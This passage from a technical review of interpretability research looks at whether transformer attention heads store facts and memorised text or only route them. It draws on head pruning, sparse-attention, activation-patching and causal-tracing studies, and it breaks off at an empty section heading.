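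The number of heads also affects how much the MLP has to do. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues) proves that a model with too few heads may need a number of weights that grows exponentially with the length of the text. If the embedding's width grows in proportion to that length, a single head is enough to store the entire input in it, and the MLP then does all of the approximation. In this construction attention only collects information, which needn't be true of ordinary trained models.

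O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, compared several designs in models trained from scratch. Besides the designs already described, they tried one in which all heads share a key and a value matrix and each adds its own low-rank correction. The smallest models trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and the others on 50 billion. Their losses on new text were:

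| Design | 128M | 1.2B | 2.5B | 6.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values | 2.903 | 2.530 | 2.389 | 2.319 |
| Grouped-query | 2.918 | 2.536 | 2.397 | 2.354 |
| One shared set | 2.929 | 2.573 | 2.408 | 2.304 |
| Latent | 2.901 | 2.564 | 2.392 | 2.377 |
| Shared set with corrections | 2.893 | 2.509 | 2.376 | 2.288 |

Sharing one set of keys and values among all heads raised the loss in the three smaller models, but in the largest it had a lower loss than both separate sets for every head and the grouped-query model's two sets. The number of sets therefore doesn't fully determine the loss, and some of the differences may be chance. The design with corrections had the lowest loss at every size, with about half the cache of separate keys and values.

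These models never had a full set of heads, so retraining couldn't have masked damage from removing any. But a model trained with fewer key and value weights can learn to store facts elsewhere from the beginning. Its success shows that separate value matrices aren't necessary, but doesn't show what they store in a model that has them. The later MMLU scores don't show this either, because O'Neill and colleagues included MMLU examples in a further round of training before the test.

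### Removing almost all attention connections

Reshaping a head changes its weights, but an experimenter can also restrict which tokens it reads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, added a gate $g_{ij}$ to every possible connection between positions $i$ and $j$. The gate is 1 with a probability that depends on the match between the query and the key, and otherwise 0:

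$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = \Big(\sum_j g_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O , \qquad \Pr(g_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i k_j^\top).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target. The procedure increased the pressure on the gates to close when the loss was below the target and reduced it when the loss was above.

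| Model | Length of training texts | Loss before | Loss after | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| Olmo 7B | 512 tokens | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

For Olmo, 0.44% is roughly one or two connections per token in an average head. In GPT-2, an average head kept fewer than ten connections in a whole text of 64 tokens, so most positions received no information through it. Olmo's loss rose by 0.047, which raised its perplexity by about 5%, but it largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks.

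An ordinary head has to spread a total weight of one over the tokens it can read, even when none of them is useful. The gates come after the softmax, so a gated head can write nothing. Many of the lost connections may have existed only because the weights had to sum to one. The remaining connections were also easier to analyse. To explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer on a set of tasks, Draye and colleagues needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections than in the original models.

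These results show that prediction needs very little routing, at least on texts this short. They provide almost no evidence about how facts are stored, because the gates remove none of a head's value and output weights. A head that turns "France" into "Paris" needs just one open connection, from the end of the question to the country's name.

Draye and colleagues also trained the gated models further, adjusting all of GPT-2's weights and using low-rank updates for Olmo. They recommend training the sparse model to imitate the original. The OV weights remained, but the further training may have changed them. A closed-book test before and after the process would show whether the facts survived, but not which weights stored them.

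### Replacing a layer with thousands of one-dimensional heads

Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between $W_V$ and $W_O$ leaves a head's output unchanged, so the head's 128 value dimensions have no natural axes. Examining them one at a time may reveal little, even if the head does several simple things. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for more meaningful units in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, using a method they call Lorsa. They trained a substitute for each attention layer, made of thousands of heads with rank-one OV circuits, to reproduce the layer's output. Each of these heads reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction, so its output at any position is a single number times a fixed vector.

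Only the heads with the largest outputs are active at each position. In Llama 3.1 8B, 128 of about 32,000 heads per layer are active, compared with 32 ordinary heads in the original. In Pythia 160M, 64 of about 6,000 are active, compared with 12. The substitute has eight times as many weights as the attention it replaces, so it redescribes the layer without compressing it. Groups of 64 or 128 heads share queries and keys, which kept their full width because narrowing them made the substitute markedly less accurate. Selecting a token to attend to seems to take more dimensions than describing each piece of information the head passes on.

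About a quarter of the units found this way were spread over several of the original heads. Removing one original head may therefore weaken a function without eliminating it, and may damage several unrelated functions.

Many of the units route information from the prompt. Some complete a repeated phrase, predicting "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text. Others write abbreviations in brackets, continue a series of numbers, or attend to the beginning of the text and do little else. In Llama, some track the topic across long stretches of text.

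A family of units in Llama handles arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three of them bring the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Another three do the same for 62. These units carry the numbers being added, which is consistent with the earlier finding that removing upper attention layers harms arithmetic more than recall of capitals.

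Other units look more like factual knowledge. In Pythia 160M, the published list includes a unit for Apple and its products, such as the iPhone, and another for years of birth and death. An automated procedure labeled each unit based on the texts on which it was most active. The Apple unit might contain the association between the company and its products. But it is in the ninth of the model's 12 layers, so it might equally pass on a signal that an earlier MLP writes whenever Apple is the topic.

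Everything a rank-one circuit writes points in the same direction, so it can store one association or connect many subjects to a single answer, but it can't store a table of countries and capitals. If an ordinary head stored hundreds of separate pairs, its substitute would need many such units, and each layer has room for them, with thousands available. Feeding the Apple unit the bare embeddings of product names, as Lv and colleagues did with countries in GPT-2, would test whether it makes the connection itself.

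## Memorised passages that disappear when heads are removed

A model that still predicts text well after losing many of its attention heads may no longer recite passages it memorised. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and its perplexity on Wikipedia articles improved from 10.08 to 9.16. But of 5,540 passages that the intact model could recite from their first 32 tokens, the pruned model could recite only 473. Among compression results, this is the strongest evidence that attention matters for memory.

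### How the gates choose heads

The on/off gate for head $h$ depends on an adjustable number $\alpha_h$ and is open when that number is positive. Training leaves the model's own weights frozen and adjusts only these numbers, to minimise

$$\max(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{intact}}) + \lambda \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on sample texts and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term penalises any increase in loss over the intact model, and the second encourages gates to close. A switch has no useful slope, so training uses the slope of $\sigma(\alpha_h)$ instead. After 1,000 steps, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro kept the gate settings from the step at which the pruned model did best relative to the intact one.

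They did this for three models with texts from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results over five draws. The last three columns show how many passages each version recited when given the first 32 tokens.

| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, gates | Perplexity, random | Recited, intact | Recited, gates | Recited, random |
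|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 |

Random pruning ruined GPT-2-XL's predictions, so its failure to recite passages is unsurprising. The Pythia results are more informative because pruning with gates eliminated more passages than random pruning did, yet perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell slightly. A general loss of predictive ability therefore can't easily explain why those passages disappeared.

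Gates tuned on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, removed fewer heads and eliminated fewer memorised passages than gates tuned on WikiText. GPT-2-XL lost 558 heads and could still recite 1,133 passages, while its LAMBADA accuracy went from 61.3% to 61.5%. Tuning on the two benchmarks removed different sets of heads, which suggests that recitation depends on many heads across the model. The random control for GPT-2-XL is unreliable here. Its passage counts are identical to those in the WikiText experiment even though the number of removed heads differs, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

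The improvement in perplexity is less surprising given that choosing the best of many settings for 1,200 switches is a mild form of training, and that the tuning and test texts came from the same benchmark. "Redundant" here means redundant for Wikipedia articles. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which also contains code and many other kinds of text, so a head that matters mainly for code could count as redundant. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not report how the models tuned on WikiText performed on LAMBADA, or the reverse.

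### How little damage stops a recitation

A passage counts as lost after a single wrong token, so a small drop in per-token accuracy can cause a large drop in the number of passages recited. If each of the 32 tokens had an independent 92.6% chance of being right, recitations would fall from 5,540 to 473, because $0.926^{32}$ is about 0.085. The pruned model could therefore have lost over 90% of the passages while still getting more than 90% of their tokens right, although real errors are not independent.

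Even a difference in hardware or software may stop a model from reciting a memorised passage exactly. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, took passages from the same public lists of text memorised by Pythia models. When they reran the intact models, 10% to 20% of the passages failed the exact-match test, although only a small fraction of the tokens were wrong. They attribute the failures to small numerical differences.

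The pruned GPT-2-XL kept more of its recitations when given a longer opening: 5.6% with 16 tokens, 8.5% with 32 and 23% with 50, even though the continuation it had to reproduce grew by the same amount. Under the same simplified assumption, its error rate per token fell from about 16% to 7% and then 3%. Perhaps much of the text was still in the model, and the weakened attention layers needed more of the passage to retrieve it. But the three sets contain different passages, and a longer opening also makes repetitive text easier to guess.

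### Sharply focused heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro attribute the losses to removing heads that focus sharply on one token. They call a head saturated at a position if it gives more than 95% of its attention to a single token. In the intact models, saturation was 1.4 times as common on memorised text as on other text in Pythia 2.8B, and 1.76 times as common in GPT-2-XL. Saturated heads also attended to the same token more often on memorised text. They propose that many heads pass on the same evidence and together give the next memorised token a large lead, which shrinks when some of them are removed.

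In Pythia 2.8B, the average gap between the two highest token scores on memorised passages fell from 8.79 to 3.60 after pruning. A gap of 8.79 makes the first token about 6,600 times as probable as the second, and a gap of 3.60 makes it about 37 times as probable. On other text from the same corpus, the gap fell only from 2.01 to 1.86. This is some evidence that pruning affected memorised text in particular, though the gap measures confidence, not accuracy.

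Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe their evidence as correlational. They did not compare memorised passages with equally predictable text that the model had not memorised, so predictability alone might explain the sharp attention. The gap may also have shrunk partly because recitation failed, since a model that is no longer reproducing the passage is generating ordinary text. The remaining heads also became less focused, with their average entropy on memorised text rising from 2.08 to 3.65 in Pythia 2.8B. Some passages may therefore have disappeared because pruning disrupted the remaining heads, regardless of what the removed heads stored.

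Sharp focus is also weak evidence about storage, because it comes from the QK circuit. The proof by Mahdavi and colleagues that attention can memorise examples uses sharply focused heads, but a head that only copies a distinctive word from the opening would be just as focused. The removed heads may have stored parts of the passages in their value and output matrices, or they may have carried cues needed to retrieve text stored in the MLPs. Setting a head's output to zero removes both its stored text and its cues.

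### New passages and old heads

Freezing the heads distinguishes these possibilities better than removing the heads does. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training a Pythia model with 160 million weights, mixing new passages into the usual data. The passages came from web pages newer than the model's original training set. They trained all the weights in one version of the model, only the MLPs in another, and only the attention heads in a third.

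When a passage recurred once every 10,000 training examples, the model with frozen heads memorised about 40 tokens of it on average, or 80% of what the fully trainable model memorised. The frozen heads could not have stored any of the new text, so the MLPs must have learned it. The heads found the right cues using only what they had learned from other text, as the definition of routing requires.

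When a passage occurred once in every 50,000 examples, neither the MLPs nor the attention heads could memorise it on their own. Huang and colleagues conclude that trainable MLPs are strictly necessary for verbatim memorisation, while the model can largely reuse its existing attention if a passage occurs often enough. The MLPs had an advantage in this comparison because they held 35% of the model's weights, against 17% for the attention heads. Allen-Zhu and Li's models without MLPs also did worse on facts that were repeated less often but caught up after long training, so Huang and colleagues' attention-only version might have needed more exposures.

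Huang and colleagues also compared a model trained on the new passages with a control that had continued training without them. They copied internal vectors from the first model into the control and checked whether the control then produced the next memorised token. In a stricter version, they copied only the input to one attention or MLP layer, so the control had to use its own weights to compute that layer's output. In most layers, more than half of the interventions that had succeeded before still worked. Because the control had never learned the passage, those layers were mostly doing computation that wasn't specific to it.

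The exceptions included the attention in layers 1 and 4 and the MLPs in layers 1 and 3, where only about 30% of the successful interventions still worked with the control's weights. Huang and colleagues infer that these components probably store some of the memorised text. Attention thus seems to store part of a passage when training can change its weights, even though memorisation mostly works with frozen heads. The method provides little evidence about whole passages, because interventions on single components produced one or two memorised tokens but almost never four.

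Nguyen and colleagues likewise conclude from their experiments on random strings that heads convey which string the model is reading and that the MLPs store the string.

### Bypassing attention in chosen blocks

A block is one attention layer and the MLP that follows it. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, bypassed attention in one block at a time in six models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights. They made every head in the layer attend only to the current position rather than deleting the layer's output, as Liu and Liu did when they pruned upper layers in Llama 3.1 8B, before rescaling. The residual stream therefore still receives outputs that are closer to normal than zeros would be.

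Bypassing an early block usually stopped recitation, but it also reduced benchmark scores to about the level of guessing and made the generated text incoherent. Bypassing a single block in the last quarter of the network often sharply reduced recitation with little effect on benchmark scores. Menta and colleagues conclude that memorisation stems mainly from attention in the deeper blocks.

Bypassing a single block had less effect in larger models, but bypassing a quarter of the blocks at once brought exact recitation close to zero in every model. Bypassing the last quarter harmed benchmark scores least. The benchmarks were perplexity on Wikipedia text and four tests of reasoning and language, such as choosing the better way to do a household task, and none measured free recall of facts.

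These results show that recitation needs late attention layers to read earlier positions, but not whether those layers also store the text. The bypass leaves every value and output weight in place, but any links stored there would go unused because the heads can't read the words they apply to.

Late attention seems to matter less for naming capital cities than for reciting memorised passages. The models tested by Ben-Artzy and Schwartz could still name capitals without attention in roughly the top quarter of their layers. A capital is a short answer, whereas a model reciting 32 tokens has to update its place in the passage with every token. The two studies used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

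### Early heads and late heads

Other studies trace recitation to heads near the bottom of the network. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) examined 442 passages that GPT-Neo 125M could complete from 50-token openings. One low-layer head stood out because it attended mainly to the rarest words in an opening. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine these words into a signature and use it to look up the passage. In one newsletter advertisement, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the opening made the model go wrong after about five of the 50 tokens it had to reproduce.

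In Pythia 1B, Eichin and colleagues found a head in the first layer that most recitation depends on. Setting its weights to zero left the model able to recite only 6 of 64 sampled passages. It also worsened the model's predictions on other text, raising loss by about 0.25 and perplexity by nearly 30%. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

A first-layer head reads vectors that no earlier layer has changed, so it is well placed to collect distinctive words. It is less likely to store the passages themselves, since it would have to hold text for nearly the whole sample and presumably for many other passages too. Eichin and colleagues describe the head as part of a shared mechanism.

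Their analysis of training also shows why removing weights is a poor way to find where a passage is stored. They measured how closely the weight changes caused by training on a passage matched the changes that would make the passage easier to predict. For memorised passages, the MLPs contributed most to this match. They then set the most influential weights outside the embeddings to zero. Most of these were in attention layers, and removing at most one in 5,000 of the weights stopped nearly all recitation. The MLPs may therefore have learned most of the text, even though recitation was easiest to stop by removing attention weights.

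In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) offer an explanation for the conflict between early and late layers. They trained image classifiers to recognise kinds of memorised passage from a model's attention weights, and two kinds emerged clearly. A model can guess passages that mostly repeat or extend a pattern in their opening, and the weights that identified these were in the lower layers. It has to recall passages of the other kind, which were identified by weights linking neighbouring tokens in the top layers. Dentan and colleagues report that 54% of the passages in the data of Stoehr and colleagues were code, which is easy to guess because of its strict syntax.

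That may explain the GPT-Neo result, but it doesn't fit Pythia 1B as well, where a first-layer head was still essential after Eichin and colleagues had filtered out code and repetitive passages. A model could need early heads to identify a passage and late heads to keep track of its position. Dentan and colleagues did not remove any heads, so their method shows which attention weights distinguish the two kinds of passage but not which ones the model needs.

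### Passages and facts

A model can also stop reciting memorised passages when its attention weights are unchanged. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited only MLP weights in Olmo 2 7B. They split each matrix into components and deleted those that had little effect on the loss averaged over many texts. A component that matters greatly for only a few passages hardly changes this average. The edit suppressed recitation but also impaired arithmetic and closed-book recall of facts. The model could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the answer.

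Editing MLPs and removing heads can therefore both destroy recitation, as one would expect if heads carry the cue and MLPs hold most of the text. The MLP edit also harms factual recall. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not ask any factual questions, so the effect of removing their heads on factual recall is unknown. The removal lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which are full of names and dates, so a wholesale loss of facts is unlikely. But most words in an article are not facts, so perplexity could improve even if many facts were lost.

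Merullo and colleagues note that the fact that Paris is the capital of France is specific but not tied to one wording. A common fact appears in many sentences and a model can give it in a few tokens, whereas reciting a memorised passage requires reproducing one sequence exactly. If every token again had a 92.6% chance of being right, the pruned GPT-2-XL would lose over 90% of its 32-token recitations but only about 21% of its three-token answers. Recitation could therefore fall sharply with only a small loss of facts, even if both depended on the same heads.

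A model can also recite a memorised passage when the prompt doesn't exactly match the training text. Huang and colleagues prompted Pythia 6.9B with altered versions of the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The model still continued with the original text when "Mr and Mrs Dursley" became "The Dursley family", or when their address became Oak Street. It produced something else when the family's name became Kingsley, or when "proud" became "glad". There's no obvious rule for which changes stop the recitation.

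A passage that seems lost may come back with a different prompt. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 125M after fine-tuning meant to make it forget particular passages. It could still recite 22% of them in full when given their original openings, and the share rose to 56% with openings that were shorter, longer or slightly reworded. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested each passage with its original opening, so the pruned GPT-2-XL may still hold some of the 5,067 passages it failed to recite.

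## Tracing where a fact is read in an intact model

Deleting heads gives later layers input unlike any they received in training, so the model may fail to produce an answer because of general disruption. Tracing methods keep every weight and change an internal vector, or block an attention connection, while the model processes a prompt. They can show where an answer first appears and which position it comes from, but not always which weights produced it.

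### Patching and knockout on one prompt

Suppose a prompt gives the example that Tiger Woods plays golf and then continues "Fact: Tim Duncan plays the sport of", where the right answer is basketball. In activation patching, an experimenter runs this prompt and a second version with George Brett, who played baseball, and saves the internal vectors from both runs. The experimenter then reruns the Duncan prompt with one vector replaced by its counterpart from the Brett run. If basketball's lead over baseball shrinks, that vector carried information that distinguishes the two athletes. Copying a Duncan vector into the Brett run instead tests whether that vector is enough to restore basketball's lead.

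Basketball might lead by 4 in the Duncan run and trail by 4 in the Brett run. If replacing one head's output cuts the lead to 1, that head accounts for 3 of the 8 points between the runs. Some of this effect may pass through later layers affected by the head's output. Path patching excludes those layers by sending the replaced output along one chosen route, such as straight to the unembedding, while everything else keeps its original value. This also prevents other heads from compensating for the change.

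Attention knockout blocks the connection between two positions by setting their attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. The attention weight between them becomes zero, and the other weights increase so that the total is still 100%. If the last position gave 70% of its attention to "Duncan", the positions that shared the other 30% now share all of it. If the probability of "basketball" falls, the prediction had relied on information that the last position read from the name. The same information may already have travelled through a lower layer or another position, so experimenters usually block several neighbouring layers at once.

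### The account built on GPT models

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a form of patching called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject to obscure what the prompt was about, then restored the original vectors at chosen places. If restoring a vector in "The Space Needle is in downtown" brings back "Seattle", that vector carries information needed for the answer.

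In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 statements. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more than the MLPs.

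Meng and colleagues also restored a clean vector while holding the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their noisy values. Restoring the vector at a low layer then did little to recover the answer, while restoring it at a higher layer still worked. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values made no such difference. The middle MLPs therefore had to process the subject before the model could produce the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs store the facts and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

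In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used attention knockout on about 1,200 prompts each in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Stopping the last position from reading the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In lower layers, stopping it from reading the other words, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35% to 45%. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the information about the subject does.

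Meanwhile, the vector at the subject's last token gains information related to the subject. Geva and colleagues multiplied this vector by the unembedding matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose to nearly half in the upper layers. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced this share by about 88%, whereas doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

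In the last step, attention extracts the answer. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer wrote a vector at the last position whose highest-scoring token was the model's final answer, compared with 31% for MLP layers. In this standard account, early MLPs enrich the subject's representation, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt, and attention heads there extract the answer.

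### What a simplified circuit kept of attention

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) examined one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays, in much more detail. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the right sport a probability above 50%. In the second post of the series, they replaced parts of the model with simpler ones and measured how often the modified model still named the right sport. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

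| Version of the circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% |
| One head's OV map reads the sport from the name at layer 16 | 98% |
| Also only the name as input, and no attention from layer 2 on | 94% |
| Also no MLPs after layer 6 | 85% |
| Also no MLP in layer 1 | 81% |

Where the table says "no attention", the researchers replaced attention outputs with their averages over many prompts.

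One of the two functions attention kept in the simplified circuit is gathering the parts of an athlete's name at its last token. Heads in layers 0 and 1 do this, and removing the attention from either layer destroyed recall. The MLPs need both "Tim" and "Duncan" because most surnames don't identify an athlete. For two-token names, the researchers could also freeze the attention patterns, so that the heads only added a transformed version of the first name to the last name.

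One head in layer 16 mainly does the other job. Multiplying its OV matrix by the unembedding vectors for the three sports gives three directions in the residual stream. The researchers could identify an athlete's sport by checking which direction scored highest, without training anything. Just after layer 1, the stream contains the assembled name, but the athlete's sport is still hard to read with this method. By layer 6, the method identifies the sport about 90% of the time. The MLPs in between must therefore supply most of the pairings of athletes with sports, and the head turns "plays basketball" into a higher score for the word "basketball".

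This head would count as a router of facts about athletes, although its weights do link an internal representation of each sport to the word for it. Reading out the answer may take many more heads for a relation such as a book and its author, which has thousands of possible answers rather than the three in this task. Nanda and colleagues also could not trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to a single MLP layer.

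### Heads whose weights pair subjects with answers

Geva and colleagues conclude that attention heads encode factual associations in their weights as well as extracting them. For each head, they used the OV matrix to build the table of token pairs described earlier. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, at least one head's table ranked the answer among the top ten tokens for a token of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, these pairs were spread over 150 heads, mostly between layers 24 and 45, and some heads held hundreds of them.

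They also found that the answer ranked about 1,000th, on average, when they read it directly from the subject's vector, but first in the attention layer's output. They rightly conclude that attention does more than pass the answer along unchanged, but the head doesn't need to store facts to do this. In the athlete circuit, for example, an MLP writes "plays basketball" in a direction that the unembedding hardly reads, so "basketball" ranks low until a head translates it.

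The table is better evidence of storage because it uses bare embeddings. But in a real run, a head reads a vector that many layers have changed, and it may not use the pairs in its table. When Geva and colleagues gave the heads early-layer versions of the subject, the extraction rate fell by up to half, so many extractions need the enriched subject. The rest might rely on pairs in the heads, on what the first layers had already added, or on answers that the relation alone makes likely.

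*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes a different division of work among heads. Subject heads attend to the subject and promote several of its attributes, while relation heads attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right kind. Either contribution may not be enough alone, but both boost the right answer. The construction by Nichani and colleagues works the same way.

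Such a relation head can hold the list of capitals without linking any of them to a country. Losing it could make a model answer with the wrong attribute of the right subject, such as France's currency. In the athlete experiment, the Google DeepMind team guessed that the golf example in the prompt mostly raised the scores of all sports and had little effect on the lookup. A subject head is more ambiguous because it may contain the link from France to Paris or only read it.

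### Early attention in Qwen models

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model recalled correctly. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further.

They began with causal tracing at the subject's last token. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs brought back the answer most strongly. In the Qwen-based models, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, and in the smaller ones it exceeded that of the MLPs. Choe and colleagues then tested the layers where the effects were most concentrated. They restored a clean vector but kept the output of either attention or the MLP at its noisy value, and measured how much of the restoring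 effect disappeared:

| Model | Stronger early effect | Lost with noisy attention | Lost with noisy MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MLP | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek version of Qwen 1.5B | Attention | 0% | 84% |

The last two columns seem to contradict the first. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a blocked attention layer, so this test understates what attention does. They therefore tried a harsher intervention, setting attention or MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers.

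For this test, Choe and colleagues used a measure similar to that of Geva and colleagues. They took the model's 50 most likely tokens and counted those close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Two words counted as close if their similarity, computed with a separate language model, was at least 0.7. "Laptop" and "computer" meet that threshold, but "cinema" and "movie" do not. In most Qwen models, zeroing early attention sharply reduced the count. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention layers.

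However, early attention may matter in these models only because it gives the MLPs the full name, as in the athlete circuit. The table fits this explanation, since holding an MLP at its noisy value still removed 84% of the effect. If early attention had already written the answer into the residual stream, later MLPs should have mattered less. The measure also counts words associated with the subject, so a model could score well and still answer the question wrongly.

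One explanation Choe and colleagues considered for the difference between families was that Qwen's heads do more when a subject consists of several tokens. But the pattern remained when they repeated causal tracing on 100 facts with single-token subjects, which also suggests that name assembly isn't the whole explanation. A head at a single-token subject can still attend to its own position, though, and send a transformed copy of the subject to the MLPs. Restoring the head's output would then restore clean information about the subject, whether or not the head had added a fact.

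They also considered whether the models' design explained the pattern, comparing MLP width, the number of heads, the sharing of keys and values, and the tokenizer and its vocabulary size. None of these accounted for it. For example, Llama and Qwen models both share keys and values among heads, but only Qwen consistently showed the strong early attention effect. The division between families also has exceptions. Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the zeroing test, GPT-2 Large showed a notable early attention effect in causal tracing, and a DeepSeek version of Qwen 7B gave inconsistent results.

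A table of token pairs for Qwen's early heads, like the one for GPT-2 XL, would help show whether those heads store facts. Swapping the early attention weights between two copies of a Qwen model trained on different facts would be a better test.

### Heads that favour recalled or supplied answers

When a prompt contradicts what a model has learned, the recalled answer and the supplied one compete. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that stated that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital of France. They used only countries whose capitals the models had already learned. They used path patching to identify "memory heads", which push the output towards the recalled answer, and "context heads", which push it towards the one in the prompt. The context heads have much the same function as the retrieval heads described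 earlier.

Setting one group's outputs to zero shifted the models towards the other answer. These are the percentages of recalled and supplied answers:

| Model | Recalled, intact | Recalled, without context heads | Supplied, intact | Supplied, without memory heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 | 97.9 | 40.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 | 93.3 | 62.5 | 99.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 97.4 |

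Across eight models, the average share of recalled answers rose from 49.7% to 93.7%, and that of supplied answers rose from 50.3% to 88.8%. The rise in recalled answers shows that a model can answer wrongly while the right answer is available in its weights. Removing heads can therefore increase the number of facts a model states.

The fall in recalled answers after removing memory heads is harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues did not ask the pruned models the same questions without the false statement. A model that answers "Rome" when the prompt contains a false statement to that effect might still answer "Paris" without it. How pruning affected the models' other abilities is also unknown.

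Jin and colleagues chose the memory heads using only capitals, but the heads also affected other relations. Removing them from Llama 2 7B raised the share of supplied answers from 80.3% to 99.9% for official languages and from 69.1% to 99.4% for continents. Heads that stored only capitals would not have this effect, so the memory heads may do something more general, such as extracting whichever attribute the relation specifies. However, one head could also store pairs for several relations.

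Heads that promote factual answers may not retrieve the facts themselves. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three earlier studies of similar conflicts and found that these heads work by suppressing copying in general. Such a head would favour "Paris" over "Rome" by lowering the score of "Rome", which already appears in the prompt, without containing anything about France. Strengthening these heads could also suppress a correct answer if it appears in the prompt. The heads' behaviour varied by subject area, and varied more in larger models.

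### Heads change roles during training

If particular heads held particular facts, we might expect them to keep holding those facts after the model had learned them. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed Olmo 7B through 40 training snapshots, using ten relations such as a company's headquarters or a film's director. For each output token, they worked backwards through the model and kept only the heads and MLPs whose contributions passed a threshold. They then classified each by whether it contributed to text in general, to the names of subjects and answers, to the answers for one relation, or to the answer for a single fact.

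The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. From one snapshot to the next, a general head had a 95% chance of keeping its role, while a head specific to a single fact had a 48% chance. Most of the 32 MLP layers remained general, with occasional changes. The model's accuracy on relations about places had reached 80% by the fifth snapshot. The model could therefore keep answering correctly while the heads that contributed to its answers changed. This is some evidence against fixed storage in individual heads, although the facts might have moved from one head to another.

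The comparison with MLPs is weaker than it looks. Hakimi and colleagues point out that an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so it will usually contribute something to every sentence and look general. A neuron could change its role without changing the layer's label. They also assigned roles using a threshold of 0.9 for MLPs but 0.1 for heads. Only a fifth of the heads specific to single facts in either the final model or the last snapshot before it were specific in both, but more than two thirds of the training took place between the two, from 838 billion to 2.7 trillion tokens.

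### Editing a fact does not locate it

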